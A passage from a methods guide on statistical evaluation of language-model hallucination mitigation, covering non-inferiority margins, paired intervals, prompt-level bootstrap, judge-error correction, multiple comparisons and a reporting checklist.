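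A wide margin can also hide a real loss. *NOLLI* (2026), which compares models on English and Korean puzzles, uses a margin of 10 points. Four models showed statistically detectable differences of up to 4.8 points between the languages but still counted as equivalent. That may be reasonable for puzzles, but a mitigation system that gains three points in precision shouldn't pass if it loses almost five in coverage. *How to Do Statistical Evaluations in ECE/CS Papers* recommends basing the margin on something concrete, such as a service agreement. The baseline should also stay the same from one version to the next. Otherwise, five successive versions could each lose 1.5 points and pass a two-point test against the previous version, for a total loss of 7.5 points.

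*How Far Can You Steer?* (Raj, 2026) tests CAA, the method that adds a precomputed adjustment to a model's activations, on four models and seven behaviors, including hallucination. For each behavior, Raj chose the steering strength that changed the behavior most while keeping losses on three general benchmarks within a fixed limit of 1, 3 or 5 percentage points, then tested that setting unchanged on new questions. At the 1-point limit, only 37.5% of the settings that used any steering still changed the behavior and stayed within the limit. At 3 points 72.7% did, and at 5 points 76.8%.

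Some settings may have failed the 1-point limit because the test was too small. Suppose steering corrects 2.5% of the answers on a 1,500-question benchmark and makes another 2.5% wrong. The interval then extends about 1.1 points either side of zero, so a setting with no real loss would often fail a 1-point limit and almost never fail a 3-point one. Raj also found that settings within the limits could still reduce abilities that the three benchmarks didn't measure.

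A curve is more useful when a paper introduces a method to readers with different priorities. Fixed limits suit a decision about a particular product, where someone can say how much delay or damage to the text is acceptable. An evaluator can also use both by drawing the curve on validation data, picking the best point within the limits and testing only that point.

Fixed limits also suit a policy whose main advantage is that it uses fewer resources. *Confidence Is Not a Promise* (2026) defines an efficiency gain as a result that is non-inferior and uses less of at least one resource, with the whole 95% interval for that resource showing a saving. A policy that matched always-backtrack with 60% fewer retries could meet this definition without being more accurate.

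### Paired intervals

All systems should answer the same prompts, because the difference between two systems is usually much smaller than the difference between an easy prompt and a hard one. Suppose a policy and a fixed rule answer the same 1,000 short questions. The policy gets 60 right that the rule gets wrong (repaired cases), and gets 40 wrong that the rule gets right (broken cases). Its gain is 2.0 points. With $b$ repaired cases, $c$ broken ones and $n$ prompts, the standard error is

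$$\mathrm{SE} = \frac{1}{n}\sqrt{b + c - \frac{(b-c)^2}{n}}$$

Here it is about one percentage point, and multiplying by 1.96 gives a 95% interval from 0.04 to 3.96 points.

The interval barely excludes zero. An exact McNemar test gives a p-value of 0.057, which is the probability that a fair coin would split the 100 changed answers at least as unevenly as 60 to 40. The interval and the test fall on opposite sides of the usual cutoff, so a careful author would call the gain borderline. If 10% of answers change, an 80% chance of detecting a true gain of two points with this test requires almost 2,000 prompts.

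Ignoring the pairing loses much of this precision. If the rule got 70% right and the policy got 72%, treating the results as if they came from different prompts would give an interval for the difference of −2.0 to 6.0 percentage points. A paired analysis requires the evaluator to store each result with its prompt. *The Deterministic Horizon* (2026) kept the outcomes for individual questions but didn't link them across conditions, so a paired test on its 5,000 questions was impossible.

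### Resampling by prompt

The formula assumes that the 1,000 cases are independent, but claims in one answer are related. If the model confuses two people with the same name, for example, it may get a whole paragraph wrong. Suppose the 1,000 cases were claims from 50 answers of 20 claims each, and the changes within an answer had a correlation of 0.2. The standard error would be 2.2 times as large, and the interval would run from −2.3 to 6.3.

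Resampling whole prompts, a form of bootstrap, accounts for this without requiring an estimate of the correlation.

1. Draw prompts at random from the test set, allowing repeats, until there are as many as in the original set.
2. For each prompt drawn, include all the claims from both systems' answers.
3. Calculate the difference between the systems.
4. Repeat 10,000 times and take the range that contains the middle 95% of the differences.

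The same procedure works for F1@K, repetition rates and average delays, but it still needs enough prompts. *Compute-Bounded Security Assurance* (2026) makes a similar point about groups of related tasks. A test of 20 prompts with 50 claims each is small, even though it contains 1,000 claims.

Many published confidence intervals are probably too narrow. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a finding that standard errors from typical language model evaluations are 40–60% too small. Correcting them would make the intervals 1.7 to 2.5 times as wide.

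Vasudev and colleagues may have underestimated their uncertainty in this way. They say they computed their intervals by resampling tasks. For one agent on 100 HotPotQA tasks, they report a success rate of 57.0% with an interval from 55.0% to 58.0%. Three runs with 55, 58 and 58 successes would have that average and range, so the interval may show only the lowest and highest run. Uncertainty from the choice of tasks should add at least 5.6 points in each direction.

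The two kinds of interval measure different uncertainties. NIST's *New Report*, a 2026 summary of statistical guidance from the US standards agency, separates accuracy on a fixed benchmark from accuracy on the wider population of similar questions. Estimates of the second are less certain because they also depend on which questions the benchmark includes, and some pairs of models differ clearly on the first but not on the second. Resampling prompts estimates the uncertainty in accuracy on the wider population. Running more seeds on the same prompts reduces the noise in the answers but can't make up for having too few prompts.

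### Seeds and training runs

For random baselines, which need several seeds, the evaluator can average each prompt's results over the seeds before resampling the prompts.

A learned policy also needs several training runs, because retraining the same system can produce a different policy. Suppose three runs beat the best fixed rule by 30, 80 and 130 points in the 1,000-flag example. The average is 80, but an interval based on the variation between runs extends 124 points in each direction, so it includes zero. Three runs are therefore too few to show that this training method reliably beats the fixed rule, even if one of the trained policies clearly does. Reports should give the result of every run, including any where the policy collapsed into a single action.

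The evaluator should choose the thresholds, training checkpoint and retry limits before looking at the test data. Hussain and Kantarcioglu fixed their probes' settings before opening the test sets in which models wrote their own answers.

### Correcting for the judge's errors

None of these intervals account for mistakes by an automatic judge. Lee, Zeng and colleagues address this in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025). If a judge accepts a share $q_1$ of true claims, rejects a share $q_0$ of false ones, and accepts a share $p$ of all claims, the corrected share of true claims is

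$$\hat\theta = \frac{p + q_0 - 1}{q_0 + q_1 - 1}$$

Suppose the judge accepts 90% of true claims and rejects 70% of false ones. In the results table, 40% of claims are true with no action, and 67.5% of the remaining claims are true with the policy. Using the judge's labels, these figures would be 54% and 70.5%, so the measured gain would be 16.5 points instead of 27.5. The formula recovers the true figures if the judge's two rates are known, but the evaluator has to estimate those rates from human-labelled claims. The interval has to include the uncertainty in those estimates.

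The correction can make a comparison worse if the judge is more accurate on one system's answers than on another's. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, compared two models on biology questions with known answers. Gemma 3 12B was 4.8 points more accurate than Qwen 2.5 7B, but one judge's raw scores put it 12.7 points behind. The judge was much worse at telling correct answers from incorrect ones when they came from Gemma. Applying the same correction to both models put Gemma 33.0 points behind. Correcting each model separately gave an interval for the difference of −63.5 to 52.8 points, which is too wide to be useful.

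Fiedler had more success with a method that starts from the human labels and uses the judge's scores to refine them. This method correctly put Gemma ahead, but its estimate of the lead, 14.9 points, was still too large. When a judge is this unreliable, the best option is to use a better judge or more human labels.

A mitigation system could cause the same problem if its rewritten claims are easier or harder to judge than ordinary text, so any correction needs separate error rates for each system. NAAIMES's *Best Practice* (2026), guidance from a network of nine countries and the European Union, recommends using the same graders and scoring criteria for every system and checking automated scores against human judgments on a representative sample.

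### Many comparisons and different levels of difficulty

Five baselines and four measures make 20 comparisons. If no real differences existed and the comparisons were independent, the chance of at least one p-value below 0.05 would be 64%. The Holm correction controls this risk. With three comparisons, the smallest p-value has to be below 0.05/3, the next below 0.05/2 and the largest below 0.05. Testing stops at the first failure. If the p-values are 0.01, 0.03 and 0.04, only the first comparison passes.

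*Decision Models for Multilingual Emotion Classification* (2026) used this correction and fixed its groups of comparisons before running any paired tests. It also disclosed that one model was added to a group later. A claim that a method achieves a gain while staying within several limits needs no such correction, because each extra requirement makes the claim harder to support.

An average gain can also combine a benefit on hard questions with harm on easy ones. If a system scores two points lower on the easy half of the prompts and six points higher on the hard half, its average gain is two points. A user who asks almost only easy questions would be better off without the system.

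Splitting the results by difficulty requires a measure of difficulty that doesn't come from the run being compared. Otherwise, the random variation that inflates recovery rates would also make the system look better on hard questions than it is. Several separate vanilla runs give a fairer measure. Human ratings are a poor substitute, since NIST found that question writers' difficulty labels were only weakly related to how difficult the same science questions were for 22 language models. The evaluator should choose the groups before the test and report an interval for each, since a group with a quarter of the prompts will have an interval about twice as wide as the full set's.

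### Reporting checklist

Before the test:

- State the main comparison, the main measure and the best fixed rule found on validation data.
- Fix the thresholds, retry limits, fallback, difficulty groups and non-inferiority margins, with a reason for each margin.
- Estimate how many prompts the test needs to detect the smallest gain that would matter.

In the results:

- Give the numbers of true, false and missing claims for every system, including no action, each fixed rule and the matched random baseline.
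- Report fluency faults, average delay, the slowest 5% of answers and all regenerated tokens beside the factuality results.
- Show relative reductions together with the counts behind them.
- Show the curve over thresholds, or the gain with the result for each limit.
- Report how often the policy takes each action, separately for true and false claims.

For uncertainty:

- Use the same prompts for every system, and store results so that they can be matched by prompt.
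- Give intervals for the differences between systems, and resample whole prompts.
- Report the number of seeds for random baselines and the result of every training run.
- Give the judge's error rates for each system, the number of human labels and whether the scores are corrected.
- List all the comparisons, correct for their number, and label any analysis chosen after seeing the results as exploratory.
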